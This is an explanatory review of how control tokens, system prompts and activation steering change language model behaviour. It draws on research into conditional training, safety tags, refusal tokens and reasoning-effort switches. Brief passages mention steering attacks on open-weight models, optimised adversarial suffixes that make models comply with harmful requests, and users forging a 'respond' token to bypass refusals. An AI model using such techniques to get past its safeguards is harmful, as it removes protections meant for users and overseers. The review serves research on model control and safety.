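# Control tokens, prompts and activation steering as ways to control language model behaviour

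## The three kinds of control signal and the question of a shared representation

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. To compute these probabilities, the model applies its weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every request, to the input. The intermediate values this produces are called activations, and they change with the input.

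Developers often need a model to behave differently for one product or even one question, and retraining it each time would be slow and expensive. Three methods avoid this. A control token is an input token, usually from outside ordinary vocabulary, that the model has been trained to associate with a kind of output. A system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language that a developer or operator places before the conversation. Activation steering changes the model's activations as it runs, most often by adding a fixed list of numbers called a steering vector. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) sort methods of adapting a model by what they modify: fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. Control tokens don't fit neatly into one category, because the model must first be trained to respond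 to them, but afterwards they work as inputs.

Control tokens, prompts and activation steering can all produce the same change in a model's output, but they may not do so through the same internal representation. If a system prompt and a steering vector do share a representation, an operator who monitors it can detect either of them, and a method for suppressing one will probably suppress the other. If they don't, neither conclusion follows.

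### One request, three signals

An operator who wants short answers can ask for them in the system prompt. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Answer using at most three sentences."

To create a control token, a developer adds a new entry to the model's vocabulary and runs training until the answers that follow it have the desired property, such as being short. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) reports a case where the goal was longer answers. The experimenters took requests to ensure that a response had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, and replaced "ensure" with a newly learned word. They tested this on a base version of Google's open-weight model Gemma, meaning one that had not been trained to follow instructions. The model never met the length constraint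 on the test instructions with the ordinary word, but many more responses met it with the new one.

For the steering vector, Stolfo and colleagues ran a model on the same requests with and without an instruction, averaged the difference in activations, and rescaled it to a direction *u* of length one. They then added this direction at a single layer, at every token position:

h̃ = h + c·u

Here *h* is the activation without steering, and *c* is a number that the experimenter chooses. For length, they tried a range of values of *c*, since a response can be more or less brief. A system prompt has no such number to adjust, so its author changes the wording and checks the effect.

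### How each signal travels through the model

Most current language models are transformers, and the three signals enter a transformer at different places. The model begins by looking up an embedding for each token, a vector that in a typical model of seven billion weights has 4,096 entries. This vector starts off the residual stream at that token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and each layer reads from it and adds its result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey called *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

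h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. At every position, each head computes three short vectors from the stream, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the current and earlier positions to determine how much of each position's value to copy. These weights sum to one, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's stream. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so software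 stores them in a key–value cache.

The brevity token comes before the user's question. Its embedding initially affects only its own position. It affects the answer when attention heads at later positions form queries that match its key and copy its value into the residual streams from which the model predicts the answer. This happens again for each token of the answer, because the model keeps the key and value stored.

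A system prompt takes the same route with more steps. No single token in "at most three sentences" means "be brief", so the model has to combine the tokens' meanings across its layers, and the result is spread over the keys and values of several positions. Wu (2025), in the blog post *On representation steering*, accordingly measures a steering prompt's memory use by the size of the cache entries it creates, which grows with each token. Architecturally, a control token is a prompt one token long. The model learned the brevity token's effect through training designed for that purpose, whereas it learned the effects of ordinary words from the training text as a whole.

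The steering vector has no token or position of its own. On any single pass through the model, the layers below the one where it is added compute what they would have computed without it. Above that layer, the vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues note of anything written there. The higher layers also compute their keys and values from the altered stream, which spreads the change to later positions. Under a system prompt, attention heads in the lower layers would read the instruction from its tokens, but a steering vector gives them no tokens to read.

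### Directions, probes and patching

To compare the three signals inside the model, we need to know roughly what a representation of brevity would look like. Most of this research starts from the linear representation hypothesis. As Barez and colleagues formulate it, a concept corresponds to a direction φ in activation space. Adding a multiple of φ to an activation *h* strengthens or weakens the corresponding behaviour, and the projection φᵀh measures roughly how strongly the concept is present in *h*. A strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and a weak version only some.

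The weak version has good support, including the success of steering. Counterexamples to the strong version include features that spread over several interacting subspaces and algorithms that depend on nonlinear transformations. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. As Ostermann and colleagues argue, that is enough for steering to work, though *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the precise reason for its success as unclear. The approximation does not justify treating any direction that works as *the* representation of a concept. For example, a vector that shortens answers is one way to control length, and the model may have others.

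Researchers often look for such a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. The probe may have picked up something correlated with the property, or later layers may ignore what the probe found. A sufficiently flexible probe can even fit noise. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and seeing how much better it does on the real ones, but this check doesn't address the other two problems.

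In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had several models summarise sentences, and trained a small neural network to predict from the activations how many tokens a model had produced so far. Predictions from the output of Llama-2-7B's second attention layer accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variance. This alone is little evidence that the count controls output length, because a model has to keep track of word order anyway, and a running count could be present in the activations without influencing where the answer stops.

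So Moon and colleagues ranked the individual units of that attention output by how well each one predicted the count, and multiplied the top-ranked units by a constant while the model wrote. When the prompt stated both the length of the source and the desired length, positive multipliers made summaries shorter and negative ones made them longer. Scaling the lowest-ranked units had little effect. When the prompt gave less information about length, or none, positive multipliers did not shorten the summaries. The units therefore affect length, but their effect depends on the length information in the prompt, which the probe alone could not have shown.

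Activation patching is a more general causal test. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and lets the computation continue. If *M* is some measure of the output, such as the number of words, the effect of the patched component *S* is

effect(S) = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

One test compares a run with the three-sentence instruction to a run without it. If copying a layer's state from the instructed run into the plain run shortens the answer, that state is enough to produce brevity, given everything else in the plain run. If copying the plain run's state into the instructed run makes the answer long again, the instructed run's state was necessary. A null result is harder to interpret, because another pathway may carry the same information.

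A patch also supplies less than a full prompt does. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) replaced the state at the last input token in one layer with the state the model had computed under a different prompt. They note that this differs from running the model under that other prompt, because the surrounding context still comes from the first one. In the example, the plain run would receive a single vector encoding brevity, but its cache would hold no instruction for later tokens to attend to.

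### Four meanings of "shared"

The claim that prompts, control tokens and steering vectors "share a representation" can mean at least four things, and evidence for a weaker version of the claim does not establish a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that the signals produce the same behaviour. A simple test is to ask the model the same set of questions under each signal and compare the word counts of its answers. A careful test would also compare accuracy and tone, since two signals that shorten answers equally may differ in their other effects. Matching behaviour tells us nothing about the inside of the model, because quite different computations can produce a three-sentence answer.

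A stronger claim is that the signals move the activations along the same direction, or within the same small subspace. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, show how to make this precise. They take a response written under a steering prompt, compute the activations on that response with and without the prompt in front of it, and treat the difference as the prompt's intervention. The prompt acts along a single direction *z* if this difference is a scalar multiple of *z* at every token. One could compute the same difference for the brevity token and check whether it and the steering vector both lie along *z*.

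Similar angles would not prove that the signals share a representation, since any added instruction may shift the activations in some common way. An unrelated instruction, such as to answer in German, is a sensible baseline. The causal evidence is that adding *z* shortens answers and that removing the component along *z* weakens the effects of the prompt, the token and the vector. Even then, the signals could differ in how their strength varies across token positions. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompts intervene strongly at some positions and hardly at all at others, whereas the usual steering vector has the same strength at every position.

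The next claim is that the same attention heads and other components carry the signals. Two signals could reach the same direction by different routes, which matters to anyone who hopes to block or monitor those routes. To test the claim, researchers can rank components by their causal effect separately for each signal, then compare the rankings. They should also check what the shared heads write, because a single head can write different things on different inputs.

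In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison between written instructions and worked examples of the same tasks. For each kind of prompt, they patched each attention head's average output from successful prompts into runs with uninformative prompts, and kept the 20 heads that did most to restore the right answer. The two lists shared seven heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. The larger model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share less than one head on average. The overlap is therefore greater than chance, but most of the leading heads differ, even though both signals are ordinary text and specify the same task. A steering vector affects only components above the layer where it is added, so a comparison that includes one is limited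 to those components.

In the strictest sense, two control signals share a representation if they produce the same complete activation state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under mild assumptions that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt's state. There are only countably many prompts, and each produces one state, while the space of possible activations is continuous. The result covers vectors computed as a difference of means. Even a vector built to match a prompt's state at one position will not match it at the next.

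The theorem is weaker evidence against a shared representation than it may sound. It builds on an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues that even two distinct prompts almost surely never produce the same internal state, so by this standard "Keep it short" and "Be brief" share nothing. Different states can also produce the same text, since many states can lead to the same next token. For most purposes, it is therefore more useful to ask about directions and components, where sharing can be partial and experimenters can measure its extent.

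### Who can use which signal

A user with text-only access can only type a request for brevity into the conversation. An operator who builds a product on someone else's model also works in text, but can put the request in the system prompt, ahead of everything the user types. Activation steering requires the ability to read the model's activations to find the vector, and to change them to apply it. The model's developer can do this, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Creating a control token requires access to the weights, but using one requires only that the service accept it in its input, so a developer can keep a token for its own software or offer it to operators and users.

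The choice of method usually depends more on access to the model than on running overhead. Wu estimates that a 100-token steering prompt adds about 2.5 per cent to the cache at a context of 4,096 tokens, compared with roughly 0.02 per cent for a steering vector, and that both become negligible in long conversations.

Access also limits what an experiment shows about risk. Mishra and colleagues warn against treating a successful steering attack on an open-weight model as evidence that users of a closed service could achieve the same result with prompts. The warning is sound, because the attacker can change the model's activations directly and those users can't. But there may still be a prompt that produces the same harmful text through different activations, and only tests with prompts can find it.

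## Control tokens trained into a model's weights

Developers usually create a control token by conditional training. They label each piece of training text, for instance by running a classifier over it or noting which website it came from, and put a token for that label in front of it. They then train the model to predict the next token as usual. To get a particular kind of text from the trained model, they start its input with the matching token. The model comes to depend on the token because it helps to predict what follows, although no part of the training rewards the model for obeying it.

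### What the model learns

A language model ordinarily learns p(x), the probability of a text *x*. With a control token *c* in front of every text, it learns p(x | c) instead. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write this as

p(x | c) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x_<i, c)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the control token *c* and all earlier tokens. Training minimises the sum of the negative logarithms of these factors, just as it would without *c*.

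An invented example shows how much one token can change. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "Your question is", and a classifier labels 800 of them good and 200 bad. The next word is distributed like this:

| Token in front | "interesting" | "unclear" | "stupid" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 480 (60%) | 312 (39%) | 8 (1%) | 800 |
| bad | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) | 140 (70%) | 200 |
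| none | 500 (50%) | 352 (35%) | 148 (15%) | 1,000 |

A model trained without labels would write "stupid" about 15 per cent of the time. A model trained with labels would write it 1 per cent of the time after the good token and 70 per cent after the bad one, with the same weights and opening words.

Without a token, the model has to infer from the earlier text which kind of sentence is coming. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write its prediction as an average over the possible labels *f*:

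p(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_f p(x_t | x_<t, f) · p(f | x_<t)

With the counts above and no other context, the probability of "stupid" is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.70, or about 0.15. In the middle of a quarrel, the model might assign a 90 per cent probability to a bad sentence, which would raise the probability of "stupid" to 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.70, or about 0.63. Supplying the good token removes p(f | x_<t) from the prediction, so the earlier text can no longer change the output through the inferred label. It can still do so through the other factor, which also depends on x_<t, so even a "good" sentence is probably a little ruder in a quarrel than elsewhere.

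### Labels from sources and labels from scores

Keskar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce didn't have to label their data by hand, because the labels came with it. They trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, including Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews and 45 sections of the forum Reddit. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and started each one with a code for its source. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a violent scene under the code for horror stories, and under the code for reviews it wrote that the knife does its job well and rated it 4.0. An additional code could set the rating in advance. For some web pages the training text included the full address, and the model could then also pick up a topic and even a date from the wording of an invented address. These are individual samples, so they illustrate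 the control but don't show how often it works.

A control token that names a text's source is only a rough guide to quality, since one website can hold both good and bad text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, instead scored the text automatically and used two tokens, good and bad. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens of text for each of three tasks: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. They put a control token before every sentence or line of code, which worked much better than labelling whole documents. For the first task, they labelled a segment bad if a classifier estimated its probability of being toxic at more than 0.00056. For the other two, the threshold was zero, so a single detected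 violation made a segment bad.

The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, with the good token supplied. Korbak and colleagues also introduced the tokens late, by fine-tuning a model that had gone through half of its training without them. Its score for personal information was 0.0018, compared with 0.0013 for a model that had the tokens from the beginning. Adding new tokens to an existing vocabulary also made the model less capable and worse at avoiding unwanted text for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning.

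The effect of conditional training on capability depended on the task. The conditionally trained models predicted the last word of a passage slightly more accurately than ordinary ones and nearly matched them on language-understanding tests. But they did worse on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where discarding the low-scoring code worked as well as conditional training or better. Their samples were also somewhat less varied. It's hard to say how much of this would hold for models thousands of times larger.

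The labels also limit what such a token can mean. In the toxicity experiment, "good" means that a classifier scored the text below 0.00056, and the same classifier later scored the model's output. If the classifier misclassifies a blunt but harmless sentence as an insult, the model learns that error too.

### Metadata and larger vocabularies

More recent work uses source labels to make pretraining more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name of each document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the document. A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent across ten benchmarks. A model trained without the domain names needed 240 billion tokens to match it.

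Gao and colleagues stopped adding addresses for the last tenth of training, because a model trained with a label on every text comes to depend on it. When they kept the addresses throughout training and tested the model without them, its average score was 50.3 per cent, compared with 55.7 per cent for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. Korbak and colleagues had tried to prevent the same problem by leaving the token off 1 per cent of sentences.

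Replacing every address with a random string gave the same average of 56.7 per cent. The gain in efficiency therefore comes from grouping documents by source and doesn't depend on what the label means. However, the meaning matters when steering with a label the model never saw in training. Gao and colleagues improved results on commonsense questions with factquizmaster.com, an address they made up, which can only work if the model uses the words in it. A random string could steer the model only towards a source that carried that string in training.

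These addresses are ordinary text, so part of their effect may not depend on conditional training. Gao and colleagues tested this by giving the same prefix to an ordinary model. Starting with en.wikipedia.org lowered the toxicity of both models' output, though it worked better on the model trained with addresses. Across the ten benchmarks, addresses chosen to suit each task raised the average score by 0.1 points for the ordinary model and 0.5 points for the model trained with addresses. The addresses therefore have some effect as ordinary prompts, and training strengthens it.

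Developers have since used readable metadata in much larger training runs. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 11 billion active parameters whose training examples each began with a line giving the type of content, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict this line as well as the text after it. Its developers then kept the line in the context but left it out of the loss, because they thought the model had probably learned to use the metadata by then and training should concentrate on the text.

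Castillo and colleagues wanted to label text for far more than source or quality. They derived the labels from the activations of another model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They filtered 65,536 features for quality and grouped related ones, which left 844 units, each with a description in words. For each stretch of training text, they marked some units as present and some as absent, and left out the rest. The control tokens of their model, Mancelle-3B, therefore get their meaning from Gemma's internal features, although Mancelle-3B may not represent those features in the same way.

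They also kept the tokens out of the text and processed them with a separate encoder. The part of the model that generates text can read the encoder's output but can't change it. To make the model rely on this channel, they spliced together pieces of different documents, so that the earlier text was often of little use for predicting what came next. If an operator supplies no signal, the model predicts the units for the next stretch of text and conditions on its own prediction.

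Control tokens steered Mancelle-3B more strongly than prompts or steering vectors steered Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size and amount of training. But when Castillo and colleagues trained the Pythia model further to follow steering instructions in its prompt, those instructions had a stronger effect than Mancelle-3B's control tokens. Strong control therefore doesn't require a separate channel when nobody is working against it, and the channel's main advantage appeared under attack. Training a model with such a channel also takes a lot of computation. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repeating any would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

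### Tags for harmful text

When control tokens appear in the training text and count towards the loss, the model learns to predict them as well as to read them. Korbak and colleagues' models could therefore produce the token marking bad text in the middle of an answer and then continue with bad text, so they set its probability to zero during generation. A developer can also use the probability the model assigns to this token as a running estimate of whether bad text is about to follow.

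In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety and inserted a special warning tag only into the unsafe passages. The tags went in at random positions and amounted to 5 per cent of the passage's length, so a passage of 200 tokens would get ten. When the model is in use, a decoding procedure called Safe Beam Search steers it away from text in which it predicts the tag will appear, without anyone supplying the tag.

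Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, extends each by one token in many ways, and retains the *k* most probable results. Safe Beam Search adds a step. For each extended answer y′, the software computes

p_τ(y′) = p(tag | y′)

which is the probability that the very next token would be the tag. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest values and picks the *k* most probable from the rest. Because the rule ranks candidates and has no fixed threshold, it discards half of them even when all are harmless. If all are harmful, half of them survive.

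Maini and colleagues tested this on models of 1.7 billion parameters, together with several changes to the training data. They rewrote unsafe pages as educational text and added examples of refusals and explanations of why some requests are harmful. After safety training, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken earlier safety training. The ordinary model then complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests. The changes to the data alone produced most of the improvement, reducing this to 20.0 per cent, and adding the tags and the search reduced it to about 8 per cent. They tried tag rates of 3, 5 and 10 per cent, and 5 per cent worked best.

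They also tried using the tag only during instruction tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to answer requests, and compliance was then about 30 per cent. They conclude that the tag has to be there from pretraining. That may be right, but the model tagged only during instruction tuning started from ordinary pretraining, and the 8 per cent is close to the figure they give for the full recipe. If the better model was also trained on the rewritten data, some of the gap is due to that data.

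In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at timing. They trained three models with the same architecture, data sources and budget of 600 billion tokens, introducing the tags and rewritten data at the start, after 20 per cent of training, or after 60 per cent. The two later starters saw only safe text until then, and a fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

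With Safe Beam Search, the earliest start gave the lowest compliance with harmful requests at all three stages tested: after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after fine-tuning on mathematics. Against suffixes optimised by an algorithm to make the model comply, however, Safe Beam Search worked better with the later starts. With ordinary sampling, which ignores the tag's probability, starting after 20 or 60 per cent was best at the first two stages, and starting at around 20 per cent was best after fine-tuning on mathematics. The model that saw only safe text was the least safe of the four after pretraining.

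The main result is plausibly due to Safe Beam Search relying on the tag's probability to track harmful content, which it does better after longer training with tags. Sam and colleagues found some support for this: linear probes on the last layer separated safe from unsafe text best when the tags had been present from the start. But an earlier start also means more tagged text in total. Sam and colleagues reply that more intervention data did not consistently make models safer. This is a good answer for ordinary sampling, where models that first saw tags partway through training often did best, but it is less convincing for Safe Beam Search, where the model that had seen the most tags usually did best. Separating the two explanations would require holding the number of tags fixed and varying only when they appear.

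### Refusal tokens

Safe Beam Search consults the tag's probability at every step. A cheaper option is to have the model decide once, at the start of its answer. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on conversations in which every answer began with one of two new tokens, "refuse" or "respond". When a question comes in, the model computes a probability for each, and the software writes the refuse token if

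p(refuse | question) > T

The operator chooses a threshold *T* between 0 and 1, and can change it without retraining the model. If the model gives the refuse token a probability of 0.3, it refuses at *T* = 0.1 and answers at *T* = 0.5. As in conditional training, whichever token is produced becomes part of the context, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that token in training.

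Refusal here covers more than dangerous requests. Jain and colleagues give the example of asking when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model corrects the author to H. G. Wells, while with a high one it answers that Orwell wrote the book in 1952.

They tested the method on 1,000 questions that a model should decline and 379 similar-looking ones that it should answer. Even before anyone adjusted a threshold, training with the two tokens raised the F1 score for refusals from 0.918 to 0.940. This score combines the share of the model's refusals that were justified with the share of questions it should decline that it did decline. The model also became more consistent, either always refusing or always answering over five attempts for 87 per cent of questions, compared with 81 per cent without the tokens.

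However, a single threshold can't be adjusted for one kind of question alone, and lowering it to 0.1 raised wrongful refusals from 13 to 23 per cent. Jain and colleagues therefore also trained a version with five refuse tokens, each for a different reason, such as safety, missing information or a request for the model's personal opinions. They lowered the threshold only for the two categories where the model refused too rarely. Correct refusals in those categories rose from about 85 per cent to 90 and 94 per cent, while wrongful refusals stayed at about 12 per cent. F1 rose from 0.935 to 0.946, but they chose the thresholds using the test questions, so the gain on new questions is probably smaller.

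The token also does not guarantee the matching response. The model still answered in 29 of the 1,048 cases where it produced the refuse token, and refused in 46 of the 323 where it produced the respond token. Many of the answers after a refuse token were replies to requests for an opinion, in which the model said that it had none and then summarised what others think. The judging model had counted these as failures to refuse, but Jain and colleagues regard them as appropriate. The 46 refusals are more of a problem for an operator who wants the threshold to determine whether the model refuses, because the model had already produced the respond token when it refused.

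Setting the threshold requires control over how the software picks tokens, but not the access to activations that adding or removing the refusal direction requires. The method also assumes that users can't type the respond token themselves.

### Switches for reasoning effort

The most widely used control signals of this kind now set how much a model reasons before it answers. Jain and colleagues group "think" and "no-think" tokens with their own because in each case a short token determines what kind of text comes next. But a reasoning switch doesn't have to be a special token.

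The clearest case is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. TechRepublic's *Simple Prompting Hack for OpenAI's New Open-Weight Models* explains that adding the words "Reasoning: high" makes the models think at length, while "Reasoning: low" gives faster answers and medium is the default. The models expect their input in a format called harmony. In an example from the guide *openai harmony*, special tokens mark the start of the system message and the start of its text. The effort setting is a line of ordinary text in the body of the message, just below the current date.

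Only the frame consists of special tokens, while the switch is written in ordinary words. It differs from a casual request to think hard because OpenAI trained the models to respond to different effort levels, a step that its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) places after pretraining. This training made "Reasoning: high" a control signal without adding a new vocabulary entry. In this respect, it is closer to the metadata lines of *Step 3.5 Flash* than to a normal instruction.

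On hosted models, a developer usually sets the effort outside the text. In an example in OpenAI's current documentation, a request to gpt-6.2-astra sets a separate effort parameter to low. The service has to turn this parameter into something that affects the model, but a caller can't tell from the parameter whether that is a special token, a line of text as in gpt-oss, or some other mechanism.

The effort parameter also does different things on different models. According to the documentation of Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models, gpt-oss accepts only low, medium and high, because the harmony format defines no other levels. Any other value returns an error. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 always reason and use the maximum effort by default. A separate switch for turning thinking on or off has no effect on GLM-5.3, so low effort is the least reasoning a developer can request. Llama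 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, accepts the effort parameter without returning an error but produces no reasoning.

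## Do control tokens reuse what the model already represents?

Conditional training adjusts a model's weights along with the control token, so the model could learn new mechanisms for responding to the token. The token could also activate mechanisms the model already uses for ordinary requests. The simplest case is a learned embedding token, where a developer adds an entry to the vocabulary and trains only its input vector, keeping all the model's other weights frozen. This token can affect the output only through computation that the model could already perform.

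However, the token needn't resemble any word. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes discrete tokens, which come from the model's fixed vocabulary, from soft tokens, which can be any vector in embedding space. Training can produce a vector far from the embedding of every existing word, and the frozen weights may then produce activations that no sentence produces. So a token trained on a frozen model must reuse the model's existing computation, but may not reuse the representations behind ordinary words.

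### New words for a frozen model

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught an instruction-tuned Gemma model with four billion parameters new words for seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. A stronger model supplied 2,100 example answers for each behaviour. Every training request ended with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank. Each new word's vector started as a copy of the vector for "accurate" or "single". Gradient descent then changed it to make the desired answers more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the model's usual answers.

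To score a word, they calculated how much of the difference between the usual answers and the training answers it reproduced:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

The model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the word for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. Using the word closed 98 per cent of this gap, which corresponds to answers of about two sentences. The seven words closed 92 per cent of their gaps on average. Some went past the training answers, closing more than 100 per cent, but the word for long answers closed only 36 per cent.

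The training objective made a large difference. When training only raised the probability of the desired answers, without comparing them to the usual ones, the average fell to 70 per cent, and the figure for a word meaning answers full of "like" fell from 103 to 30. A weak result may therefore mean that training failed to find a good vector, even if the model has a suitable representation.

Combining new words with old ones gives better evidence of reuse. Hewitt and colleagues tested five words that they had trained only in the phrase "Give me a ___ answer". Across several phrasings, the new words closed 75 per cent of the gap on average, but this fell to 24 per cent when the prompt asked for an answer that was "not" of that kind. No training example had paired a new word with "not", so the model was probably applying its existing handling of negation to an unfamiliar vector. Requests for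 two behaviours at once worked less well, closing 52 per cent of the gap, though more varied phrasings in training raised this to 76 per cent.

Learning a single vector can also work as well as changing the model's weights. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared learned words with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional weight matrices. The learned words did better with the same data and training settings, though settings that suit one method may not suit the other.

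### The model's own description of a new word

Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what its new words meant, a method they call self-verbalisation. They put twelve questions about each word to Gemma, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger Google model, condensed the replies into one written instruction. Using this instruction in place of the word closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 92 per cent for the words themselves. This suggests that English can express much of what the vectors encode.

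But the description isn't purely Gemma's. Each question also asked for an answer of the trained kind, so Gemma's replies could show the behaviour as well as describe it, and Gemini may have summarised what they showed. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the "like" word. Synonyms, which need no summary, did much worse. Gemma's leading synonym for each word closed 25 per cent of the gap on average, and its best one closed 39 per cent.

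Some of the synonyms that worked make little sense to a person. In an early trial, Gemma listed ten synonyms for the single-sentence word, including "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a request cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same phrase cut the median from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been given the learned vector. Another of Gemma's suggestions, "record", had no effect. Apparently both models already associated "lack" with brevity, and the learned vector led Gemma to the word.

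But Gemma introduced the list with a false explanation of the new word, saying it was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Park and colleagues found that a model asked about a learned word occasionally invents other new words. So part of a description may work even if the description is not an accurate account of what the vector does, and only a test like the one with "lack" can show whether it works.

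Larger learned inputs can be harder to put into words. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) describes a prompt of 256 learned vectors that makes a frozen model imitate a version with further training in mathematics. The vectors moved the frozen model's next-token probabilities most of the way to the other version's, mainly by making it check intermediate results. They could not be read as words. The ability to check results was already in the frozen weights, but equivalent written instructions did not bring it out as fully.

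### The same totals from different answers

A token can also get its meaning from definitions alone. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, took 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations, the term for a model's plausible but false statements. They replaced every occurrence of the word with a new token and trained only that token's vector to predict the text. Then they put the token into the system prompt of Llama 3.1 8B and asked 1,000 factual questions. These are the percentages of each kind of response:

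| Addition to the system prompt | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 25.1 | 28.7 | 46.2 |
| do not generate [new token] | 17.6 | 21.9 | 60.5 |
| generate [new token] | 16.5 | 31.2 | 52.3 |
| do not generate hallucinations | 15.5 | 19.1 | 65.4 |
| all the definitions, and do not generate [the concept] | 17.5 | 21.6 | 60.9 |

Asking for the token raised hallucinations and forbidding it lowered them, so the model treated it somewhat like the word it had replaced. Hallucinations fell because the model answered fewer questions, and the share of attempted answers that were correct did not improve.

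The token and the full definitions gave almost identical totals, but they often led to different outcomes on the same question. Sastre and Rosá measured the agreement between them as 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from questions where any small change to the prompt would alter the response.

### Tokens distilled from instructions

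Hewitt and colleagues trained their words on examples of a behaviour. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, instead trained a token to reproduce the effect of a written instruction. They ran two copies of the same frozen model. One copy, the teacher, received a question *x* and an instruction *I*, such as "Answer in French." The other, the student, received the question and a new token *b*. Training changed only the token's vector, to minimise

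KL( P(y | x, I) ‖ P(y | x, b) )

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities for the answer *y* are from the teacher's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Each instruction came in ten wordings, so that the token would capture the request rather than one particular wording of it.

For single behaviours, the tokens worked about as well as the instructions. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, complied with the token in 92.0 per cent of answers and with the instruction in 91.7 per cent. Training had aimed for this match in output, so we can learn little from it about what happens inside the model.

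Combining behaviours is a harder test. Radevski and colleagues trained a composition token to go between two behaviour tokens, keeping the behaviour tokens and the model frozen. The teacher received both instructions, and the student received the question followed by the three tokens. They trained the composition token on 11 behaviours and held out four: German, title case, answers of 70 to 90 words, and answers of three sentences. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that met every requirement when the combination included at least one held-out behaviour.

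| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tokens with the composition token | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| Behaviour tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 66.4 | 47.1 |
| Behaviour tokens side by side | 62.1 | 33.2 |
| Written instructions | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Tokens and instructions together | 76.3 | 62.9 |
| Merged adapters | 44.8 | 17.6 |
| Activation steering | 0.5 | 0.1 |

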